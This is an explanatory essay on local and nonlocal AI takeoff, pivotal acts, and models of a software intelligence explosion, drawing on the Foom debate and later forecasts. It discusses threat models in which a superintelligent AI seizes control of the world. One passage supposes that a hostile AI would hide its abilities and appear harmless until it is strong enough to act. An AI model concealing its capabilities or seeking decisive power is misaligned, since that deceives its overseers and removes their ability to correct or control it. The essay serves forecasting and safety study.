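# Local and nonlocal AI takeoff, and when pivotal acts make sense

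## What local takeoff, nonlocal takeoff and pivotal acts are

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, describes it more loosely as AI going "from being a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". A takeoff is local if one project, such as a company, laboratory or government programme, outstrips the rest of the world. It is nonlocal if many projects advance together and none outstrips the rest combined.

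Many people who write about takeoff fear that an AI far more capable than humans, with goals that humans do not share, would seize control of the world or kill everyone. A pivotal act is a deliberate action by one actor that permanently ends this danger, or makes that much more likely. In most discussions, the actor uses a powerful AI to do this. Pivotal acts are related to takeoff because what one actor can do to end the danger for everyone depends on how far ahead of the others that actor is.

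Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the economist Robin Hanson, who argued with Yudkowsky over local takeoff in a long exchange known as the Foom debate. They and their readers have used the same few words, especially "fast" and "slow", to mean quite different things.

### One project or many

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides a takeoff into stages, which *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary from Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, sets out. A machine first passes human level. It then reaches what Bostrom calls crossover, the point beyond which the system itself does most of the work of improving it. Later a single system matches the whole of human civilisation, and strong superintelligence lies beyond that. Bostrom ties the pace to a ratio:

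rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. After crossover, optimization power grows with the AI's own ability. In this feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better.

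Crossover requires more than a product that helps its own makers a little. Grace's summary uses Google as an example. Suppose the company makes search 10% faster, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. It saves 0.05% of its time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Google does improve itself, but the effect is so small that it hardly matters. If its products did nearly everything for its employees (fed them, drove them, organised their thoughts), improving them all by 10% at once might make the staff close to 10% more productive, which would be crossover.

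In Yudkowsky's account of a local takeoff, crossover happens inside one project. A single AI begins to improve itself, and gets better at improving itself, while everyone else's research continues at the old pace. It surpasses the whole world's ability to control it before others can catch up or intervene. This scenario is nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky later suggested that recursive self-improvement was not strictly necessary to the scenario, which is local because capability accumulates in one place.

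Hanson imagines many machines, whereas Yudkowsky imagines one. Hanson expects whole brain emulations, which are working software copies of human brains, to enter the economy as an input, somewhat as electricity did. World output might then double within months, but no project or small set of projects would have a system that outstrips everyone else's. The engineer Eric Drexler imagines a different kind of nonlocal takeoff, with a great many separate AI services, each better at its own task than any general-purpose system. One of those tasks is AI research. Drexler treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, ranging from the entire world working to improve a system to a lone system improving only itself, with real cases in between.

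A takeoff is still nonlocal if one project is ahead of every rival, even by a year, but no project ever outstrips the rest combined. A project's lead is the time between when it reaches a given capability and when the next project does. Leads shrink through diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities from the leader to others by publication, hiring, copying, purchase or theft.

### Speed and smoothness

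How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from whether it is local. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test, which looks at the world economy. In the wording that AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. So a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense passes through some years of growth that would astonish any living economist before it reaches the truly wild years. In a fast one the economy skips the intermediate stage. (If output never doubles within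 a year at all, there is no takeoff to classify.)

Calendar time may also be the wrong thing to count. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, *Redefining Fast Takeoff*

 proposes to count how much alignment work (work on making AI do what people want) humanity can get done between human-level AI and superintelligence. Its example is a project that reaches human level by simulating people who keep their good will towards humanity. The simulated people can work on the problem too, and run fast, so a takeoff of a few days might still be fully under control.

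A third distinction is whether a takeoff is continuous, meaning that capability never jumps far above what past progress would have led people to expect. A continuous takeoff can still be fast. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. People had been calling this kind of takeoff slow, but it is moderate on Bostrom's timescale.

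*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that even smooth progress can fail Christiano's test, because AI may be too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output until late. Suppose AI makes up 1% of world output and grows tenfold every year while everything else stays constant. Total output rises by about 9% in the first year, by about 83% in the second, and more than fivefold in the third. AI output grows smoothly throughout, yet no four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling.

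Locality gets mixed into discussions of takeoff speed because the best-known statements of the question combine the two. Christiano (2018) opens *Takeoff speeds* by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group, which he labels fast, with a continuous and distributed acceleration. These pairings are natural, but a fast takeoff can also be distributed, and a slow one can be local.

The "Flash economy", a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, is an example of a fast, nonlocal takeoff. After a key breakthrough, several AI systems become superintelligent over several months. That is far quicker than past progress would suggest (though again moderate by Bostrom's time-based classification), but it leaves enough time for capabilities to spread, so no system gets far ahead of the others. Groups of systems eventually agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid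 fighting.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes a takeoff that is gradual but local. He grants that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster, with no sudden jump. At some point the leading AI companies "go quiet", using public research while keeping their own discoveries secret. The front-runner is a year ahead of the second project, and leaks, spies and sales cut that lead to six months. Kokotajlo equates six months of progress at that point with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, although half a year multiplied by 10 to 100 is only 5 to 50 years. The takeoff would be local if this lead let one project overpower the rest, but whether it would be large enough is an empirical question.

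### Unipolar, collective and decisive

People often use "unipolar" and "multipolar" to mean local and nonlocal, but strictly the terms describe the outcome of a takeoff. *Paths to singleton* distinguishes between a singleton, in which one superintelligent agent controls everything, and a stable multipolar outcome, in which several agents each keep control of some resources. A nonlocal takeoff could still end in a singleton if the projects merged or one of them later beat the others. A local takeoff could end without one if the leading project chose not to rule the world.

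"Individual" and "collective" takeoff are closer to true synonyms for local and nonlocal takeoff. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) uses both terms, and includes an intelligence explosion and a hardware overhang among the routes to an individual takeoff. A hardware overhang is a stock of computers already in place that a new AI could spread onto. Some writers divide nonlocal takeoff further, reserving "collective" for systems that grow side by side and "multipolar" for systems that compete.

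Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", as quoted in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). The level needed depends on the era, since weapons that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that now.

Historical examples are hard to agree on. Joshua Fox, a participant in that discussion, offered Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards also had disease, hostages and large numbers of local allies. Fox also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs. One reply was that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the country could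 have done it, a small group within it would have struggled to, which matters if the actor in question is an AI company.

Sotala also describes a weaker notion, a major strategic advantage, which is enough for an AI to pose a catastrophic risk to human society but not to dominate it.

### Pivotal acts

The term "pivotal act" comes from Yudkowsky. His article *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, this means events that overturn the strategic situation and either secure a good long-term outcome or make one drastically more likely.

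The page's main example is an AI that can build molecular machinery but that its makers have barred from modelling human minds in any detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed. They then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that one day outside gives each of them about 27 years to think. This does not save the world, because the researchers still have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, and they might fail. But before the upload they were racing everyone else at equal speed, and now they have practically unlimited time to check their work. The best strategy after the upload is therefore quite different from the best strategy before it, which is enough for Yudkowsky to call the upload pivotal.

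He also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A card that changes the aces still in the deck from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, and the fifty uploads are meant to be such a card. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by 1% isn't pivotal either. A joker that prevents any ace from ever appearing would be momentous, though not necessarily good.

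Arbital's list of candidate pivotal acts includes raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive today, and using a limited AI to prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not on the list. A world government with a strong monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

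The list is strict in order to stop arguments that link a project to AI safety through a long chain of effects. For example, a researcher seeking an AI safety grant to write about robotic trucks and unemployment might argue that the paper is relevant because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Yudkowsky objects that the paper would be one of many inputs into a large pool of good things, while the uploaded researchers would be the only uploads in existence. He therefore made "pivotal act" a guarded term. According to *Guarded definition*, another Arbital page, people guard a term when they expect pressure to stretch its meaning, and stretching it anyway is "an unusually strong discourtesy".

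The strictness also helps decide what AI to build. It is trivial to make an AI that is perfectly safe but can do nothing pivotal; Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The hard part is finding a pivotal act that an AI could perform without the abilities that make it dangerous.

Yudkowsky has agreed to one change in the meaning of "pivotal act". Originally, "pivotal" covered any event that decided the long-run future, including an AI destroying humanity. This made it awkward to discuss how hard pivotal acts are, because the answer depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts, and destroying it looks much easier than saving it. In November 2021 the page changed to match what researchers had come to mean, and "pivotal act" now covers only the good events. The bad ones are called "existential catastrophes", and both kinds are "astronomically significant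 events".

The meaning of "pivotal act" has continued to shift. *What are "pivotal acts"?* reports that the term typically refers to a unilateral action with powerful AI that significantly reduces the risk, usually by delaying other AI projects, for instance by destroying the computing hardware they need. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many people hear the term as an order to take over the world with AI. Arbital's definition requires neither force nor domination, and one proposed pivotal act, human intelligence enhancement, would not need a decisive strategic advantage.

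The strict definition of "pivotal act" matters when judging a delay. Holding up every AI project for six years is a pivotal act if somebody has a plan that will make AI safe within that time. Without such a plan, the world faces the same risk six years later. Some readers still object to the attempt to restrict the term. They say that calling a looser usage rude doesn't make it rude, and that the meaning of a phrase made of two ordinary words was always going to drift.

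## The case for a local takeoff

In 2008, during the Foom debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted that AI development would at some point bring a "fast, local increase in capability" (the debate was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*; Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). A takeoff of either a week or two years would fit his argument, because human thought is so slow compared with a 2 GHz processor, which performs about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^17 in two years. He was much stricter about "local", requiring that the system that improved itself keep the gains.

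So Yudkowsky's argument requires both that an AI working on AI gets large returns and that those returns stay with the project that produced them.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much extra thinking ability an AI gets back when it spends its thinking ability on improving itself. He writes this return as k, a symbol he takes from nuclear physics, where k is the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor goes on to produce. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released at once had been enough to give the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pile illustrates how much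 can depend on whether k is just above or just below 1, and on how soon the returns arrive. (Yudkowsky adds that uranium isn't intelligent and that he doesn't mean to argue by analogy.)

If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Each improvement is so much harder to find than the last that a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would get only a little more done than one. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy, which has been growing roughly exponentially for decades, and no single AI contributes more than a small share of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, the first AI to reach that point rapidly becomes far more capable. It can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other people's computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

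His evidence for a high k comes mostly from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. Farming, science and computers then brought people large gains even though their brains stayed the same. An AI could use such gains to improve its own thinking, which people could not do, so its growth should be steeper than anything in economic history.

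This is suggestive, but it doesn't come close to measuring k. Yudkowsky says that what is hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers, and the reverse could be true as well. He also grants that nobody understands thinking well enough to calculate when an AI would take off, the way Enrico Fermi could calculate when his nuclear pile would go critical.

The 2008 debate has more concrete reasons to expect a jump, including how quickly an AI could gain hardware. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a working AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Even if its methods were so crude that ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times better at improving itself, the gain would be large, and every later improvement would run on the extra hardware. Yudkowsky also doubts that many small minds can replace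 a big one, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees together can't do what a human can.

The speed of computers is another reason to expect a local takeoff. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while processors were already running at two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky thought hardware had advanced far beyond anyone's knowledge of how to make it think, so whoever worked that out would get high-grade thought at computer speed all at once.

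He expected the biggest jump to come from insight, once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do it. The AI would have to be able to rewrite the standard AI textbook, not just tinker with its own code. In 2013 he guessed that an intelligence explosion needs much more than a program that optimises other programs, but much less than a fast, massively parallel version of John von Neumann.

In 2008 Yudkowsky also described a development that would count against his view "to some degree". Researchers with only partial insight might use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, with little help from the AI itself. He thought this was possible but unlikely. Progress up to the mid-2020s looked a lot like it. That doesn't refute him, because his analysis rules out only a possible next stage, in which an AI's ability keeps rising smoothly past that of very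 smart humans without the AI ever learning to improve itself. But it does make the later, more gradual versions of his argument more important than the original.

### Why the gains would stay in one place

High returns don't automatically give anyone a lead. Yudkowsky asks why the country that knows most doesn't pull further and further ahead, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. Early humans did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because chimpanzees couldn't acquire humans' useful mutations.

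Whether AI projects are more like countries or more like species depends on how easily improvements move between them. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought they would hardly move at all. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. Their thoughts are then in effect written in different languages, even if they run identical source code. If their designs also differ, each can relearn everything from the raw data more easily than it can import what the other has learned. A system can also improve its own code far more easily than it can sell the improvement to a system with a different design.

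Sufficiently sophisticated AIs could get round this by understanding and adapting each other's improvements. But AIs capable of that could also do AI theory, and according to Yudkowsky, the takeoff begins when an AI can do AI theory. The ability to share improvements would therefore arrive too late to spread the takeoff among them.

Yudkowsky's most extreme local scenario also has only a few leading projects, which publish little. One of them finds a basic improvement that pushes k above 1, and a rival seven days behind has no hope of catching up. No single one of these conditions is essential, because high enough returns would make the takeoff local by themselves. If a simple trick gave its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds, the runner-up would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. (Yudkowsky says he doesn't believe in anything so extreme.) The discoverer would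 also have no reason to sell the trick, since using it would be worth more than any buyer could offer.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had made some concessions. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their authors shared algorithms, and Hanson had argued that AI designs would become more alike as good ones replaced bad ones. Yudkowsky still expected a local takeoff, but he no longer found the alternative "completely unthinkable". He probably should have conceded more. The leading companies now build large language models along broadly similar lines, and a training method that works at one company often works at another. Incompatible designs are therefore a much weaker barrier to sharing than they seemed in 2008, so the case for a local takeoff has to depend on secrecy and the size of the returns.

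### The software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the present version of the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The argument doesn't require a single brilliant insight or a machine that breaks into the world's computers. They imagine AI that can do every task in AI research, and hold the amount of hardware fixed. Any further progress has to come from software, meaning better algorithms, training methods, data, and the programs wrapped around a model to help it use tools. If progress keeps accelerating anyway, that is a software intelligence explosion. It would be quick for the same reason as Yudkowsky's third scenario, because nobody has to wait for new chips.

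The initial acceleration comes from copying AIs. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so once training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands and would reach many millions within a few years. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do research on AI software, most of them far from the frontier. Comparing these numbers overstates the AIs' advantage if the first AI to match a human expert needs thousands of seconds to do one second's worth of expert work. Ten million copies would then equal only a few thousand people. But the computing power needed to run a given system falls quickly as software improves.

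Eth and Davidson think that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. What happens after that depends on whether the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

In their toy version, one AI writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers double its efficiency. The first doubling therefore takes two months, after which two AIs fit on the same hardware. If the next doubling needs three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it needs six, they take three months, so progress slows down.

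The general rule uses a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Let R be all the research done so far and S the efficiency of the software. Then S grows in proportion to R^r. To double S, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it, which halves the time:

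length of a doubling / length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last, and if r is 0.7, about 1.35 times as long. These ratios compound quickly. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that r never changes.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
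|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

Progress is fast at first even in the slow cases. With r at 0.7, the first five doublings take about 300 days, a gain of roughly thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to the yearly progress of leading AI systems when they wrote, including hardware growth and extra spending.

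Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson add a cruder figure of about 4 for algorithms in general, but they advise treating it with particular caution. It comes from dividing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

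Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures upwards, because most of them measure only reductions in the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard. The figures leave out much of the gain from refining a model after training and all of the gain from new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission might raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

These numbers are less certain than they look. A research field's head count is a poor measure of effort if the quality of the researchers changes, and the upward adjustments are based on judgement rather than measurement. The numbers also have little independent confirmation. Davidson and Houlden built a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, adding the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns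 from having many researchers work at once. But they acknowledge that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

### The shortage of computing power

The main objection is that AI research requires experiments, and experiments need chips. During the years used to estimate r, the supply of chips grew enormously along with the number of researchers. An estimate based on head counts therefore credits the researchers with progress that may have come from the chips. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of hardware might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

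Suppose research depends equally on researchers and on experiments, so that doubling only one of them multiplies the output by about 1.4 (the square root of 2). If the number of experiments is fixed, progress accelerates only when r is above 2. At r = 1.5, each doubling would then take about 1.12 times as long as the last, instead of 0.79 times, so progress would slow down.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms improve until a laptop can train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, anyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size. If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of experiments the same hardware can run, both inputs grow together, and the threshold goes back to 1.

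The reply works only if the useful experiments stay the same size. If researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training run their chips can support, efficiency gains won't reduce the computing power each experiment takes, because the biggest run grows as fast as efficiency does. Eth and Davidson have some evidence that small experiments are enough, since OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This supports their side, but predicting how a known method will behave at a larger scale is easier than discovering a new method that works only at that scale. They raise a similar worry, that past researchers may have been finding the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware made possible, and fixed hardware would provide no new scales.

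Eth and Davidson also reply that abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment runs, design it better, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and study the results more closely. Research could also move towards prompting, fine-tuning and the programs around a model, which need less computing power. They still lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, a range that runs from 85 years to a little over three months in the table above. They call an explosion "at least decently likely" on these assumptions, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

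Training time is another obstacle, since a leading model can take months to train. Proponents reply that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If its algorithms become thirty times more efficient, it can cut a two-month training run to twenty days and still have a tenfold gain to put toward a more capable model. Further efficiency gains can then make the next run even shorter.

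That can't go on indefinitely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also from Forethought, looks at how long it takes to go once round the loop, from one improvement to the next improvement that builds on it. The smooth curves in most models conceal this delay. If each trip round the loop always takes at least some minimum time, capability can still grow faster than exponentially for a while, but it can't shoot up to infinity at a finite date, as it does on paper whenever r stays above 1. The paper suggests that the growth rate may climb from human speed towards machine speed and then level off. (It uses the letter r for a different quantity, an exponent in a growth equation. The threshold is 1 for both, but the values are not interchangeable: an r of 1.5 here is an exponent of about 1.33 there.)

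This removes the infinities, which hardly anyone believed in, but leaves most of the danger. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of ordinary AI research every year. The paper also warns that a few measurements can't show whether an explosion is under way, because returns that look high now may fall later, or the reverse.

### From fast to local

The software explosion model describes a single laboratory. If r is above 1, that laboratory accelerates, and so does every other laboratory that automates its research. If several laboratories automated their research within a few weeks of each other, or if the leader's methods and models spread as quickly as it produced them, the takeoff would be fast and nonlocal. The model predicts a local takeoff only if we also assume that the other laboratories do not keep up.

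There are decent reasons to think a leading laboratory's discoveries might not spread to its rivals. A laboratory that improves only its software doesn't need outside suppliers, so it has less need to share what it knows. It can use its best systems internally for months before it sells them. Its automated researchers don't publish papers without permission or leave to join a competitor, which closes two of the usual routes for discoveries to spread. And as progress accelerates, a rival who is a few months behind falls further behind in capability.

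The obvious weak point is theft. A thief who copies the AI model's files gets the leader's whole AI research staff at once, though the thief still needs enough chips to run it. Eth and Davidson want companies to have security strong enough to resist well-funded governments before they let AI greatly accelerate their research. They propose this for safety, but it would also help the leader keep its lead. Governments that watch only the supply of chips might not notice this kind of takeoff, because it is modeled as happening without any change in hardware.

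The case therefore depends on how long a project has to keep its advantage to itself. In 2008 Hanson objected that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". A few months might be enough if r is well above 1, but if r is below 1, the leader would have to keep its secrets for years while rivals automated their own research.

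## The case for a nonlocal takeoff

Hanson opened the 2008 debate, and the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, with a story about a company. The story doesn't mention AI and starts from the fact that people use tools to improve other tools. Sometimes these improvements form a loop, where A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next a lot, all the tools in it can improve very quickly for a while. Such bursts usually die out, and Hanson counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

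UberTool Corp thinks it has found the next one. It asks a venture capitalist for money to push a set of tools through a burst of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents on the way, but it plans to keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asks what would convince the investor that UberTool had even that chance.

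Yudkowsky's local takeoff follows the same pattern, with an AI in place of the toolmakers. Hanson argues that anyone who rejects the UberTool scenario needs a reason to believe the AI one.

Hanson thinks the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to running UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He understood where computing was going long before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team using its tools to build better ones. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that even a look at modern software would have helped him much, because a useful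 tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools barely affected the human brain, which was doing the work, whereas an AI could improve its own thinking. This difference is real, but the AI would still have to find thousands of small insights, and find them faster than everyone else put together.

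### Why UberTool would trade

Hanson also thinks UberTool would be foolish to seal itself off. In a 1999 essay that he reused in the debate, he accuses futurists of dreaming of autarky, or self-sufficiency. They imagine space colonies that make everything they need, although colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants those. They also imagine a small group outgrowing the world through private advances, although advances in one place now depend on advances everywhere else. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but small groups that trade stay far ahead of them.

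On this view, a company with excellent tools does better by selling them and buying others' discoveries. Its customers and suppliers then grow along with it.

Yudkowsky's answer was that trade matters less as a project "swallows" its own supply chain. Even the Soviet Union probably couldn't have conquered the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because it couldn't have built the chip factories needed to make more. Software that does research on software doesn't have this problem. Suppose several states run emulated human researchers at 10,000 times human speed, and one state gets a 50% speed-up fifty minutes before the rest. Those fifty minutes give its researchers nearly a year to find the next improvement.

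He conceded, though, that a 50% advantage wouldn't grow much if most of the research each group used came from outside it. So the two men disagree about how much of its progress a leading project produces itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer does its hard work on its own chips, even though sending data to a distant specialised machine costs almost nothing. This was a good example in 2008, but it is weaker now because most people who use a large language model send their requests to a data centre.

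### Fast growth, widely shared

Hanson treats locality as a question about how far the best competitor will be ahead of the second best, as when several firms are making the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The gap tends to be wide if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, if earlier wins make later wins easier, or if some firms have far more resources. It tends to be narrow if firms need parts from each other, if information leaks, if they share standards, or if they own large stakes in one another. Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added others, including how differently the competitors are built and how quickly their output becomes an input to their next round of work.

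So they largely agree about what would make a takeoff local, but they disagree about how far AI will meet those conditions. Hanson's evidence is that big innovations have become less winner-take-all. The form of life shared by all living things on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he attributes mainly to information leaking more easily and standards being more widely shared.

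Hanson still expects a fast takeoff. He sees history as long periods of steady growth with rare jumps to a faster rate, which came with animal brains (about 600 million years ago), humans (2 million), farming (10,000) and industry (200). From this pattern, he expects the next transition to take a few years at most and to leave a world economy that doubles every week to every month. With monthly doublings, output would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. But he doubts that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

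Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was extending a curve past the point where its causes change. Human brains running at human speed had produced all the recent growth. Yudkowsky saw no reason to make the same forecast for drugs that raised intelligence and for an AI that redesigned itself. He could believe that the economy would double every seven years if the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but for the AI, a doubling time of one month seemed far too slow.

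Hanson answered that his estimate was an average over many possible inventions, and he put the chance that the pattern would break at between a quarter and a half. He also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the basic process of thinking matter most, the arrival of humans should have raised growth much more than farming or industry did, yet the three jumps look similar in size. I don't put much weight on growth figures for two million years ago, and neither man could settle the matter with them. Hanson's better reply was that Yudkowsky's theory was about speed and did not yet predict how unequal the transition would be.

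A shared takeoff might still be a disaster. Yudkowsky noted that AIs could trade improvements with each other while humans got nothing, because human brains can't easily use those improvements. Many AIs with goals hostile to ours could then compromise among themselves and take off together.

### Weaker versions come first

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post that summarises Christiano's later debate with Yudkowsky, describes Christiano's argument that if someone can build an impressive thing this year, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive version last year. The earlier version is usually still worth having, so it earns money and attracts competitors. By the time the transformative version arrives, many firms are already working on nearly the same thing. This case for gradual progress doesn't depend on brain emulations or two million years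 of growth data.

Christiano applies this to self-improvement too. He expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, and to have already sped up research by then. He accepts that the process eventually runs away, and he still gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff as defined by his own economic test.

AI research is also just one kind of work. Christiano expects AI to pass humans at different tasks at different times. He guesses that it will be superhuman at 15% to 60% of tasks before it is superhuman at AI research, though he admits he made up the numbers. Even within research, he expects AI to take over some parts while people still add value in others. In 2022 he predicted that when AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year elsewhere in the economy. He thinks firms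 could share the improvements such systems make, much as they share research now. By 2026 the leading companies were selling general-purpose models on a huge scale while people still directed most of their research, which is roughly the order he expected.

Yudkowsky replies that progress looks smooth only in hindsight, once somebody has found the right thing to plot. The post illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. The growth rate is constant, but someone publishes a minor paper in the year the IQ goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

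He adds that the weaker versions may not show up in the economy at all. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology works, but a dangerous AI won't wait for regulatory approval. An AI with hostile plans might also hide its ability. If its IQ were 200 and doubling every six months, and it needed 800 to build a decisive weapon, it would do best to look harmless for a year.

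Some inventions have no useful weaker version. Yudkowsky's examples are the atom bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which was not made by quadrupling the wingspan of an earlier failed aeroplane.

#### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the step from chimpanzees to humans. Going from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, and not much happened. The next quadrupling produced language, mathematics and spaceships. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky as saying this "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, much as a machine becomes far more powerful once it has its last gear.

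Christiano finds the example awkward but thinks it has a flaw. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology or science, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. The blog post compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years, forgets to have a sales department, and then opens one. Sales jump overnight, but only because of an oversight that no normal company would make. AI companies work hard on usefulness, so they should pick up easy gains as they go.

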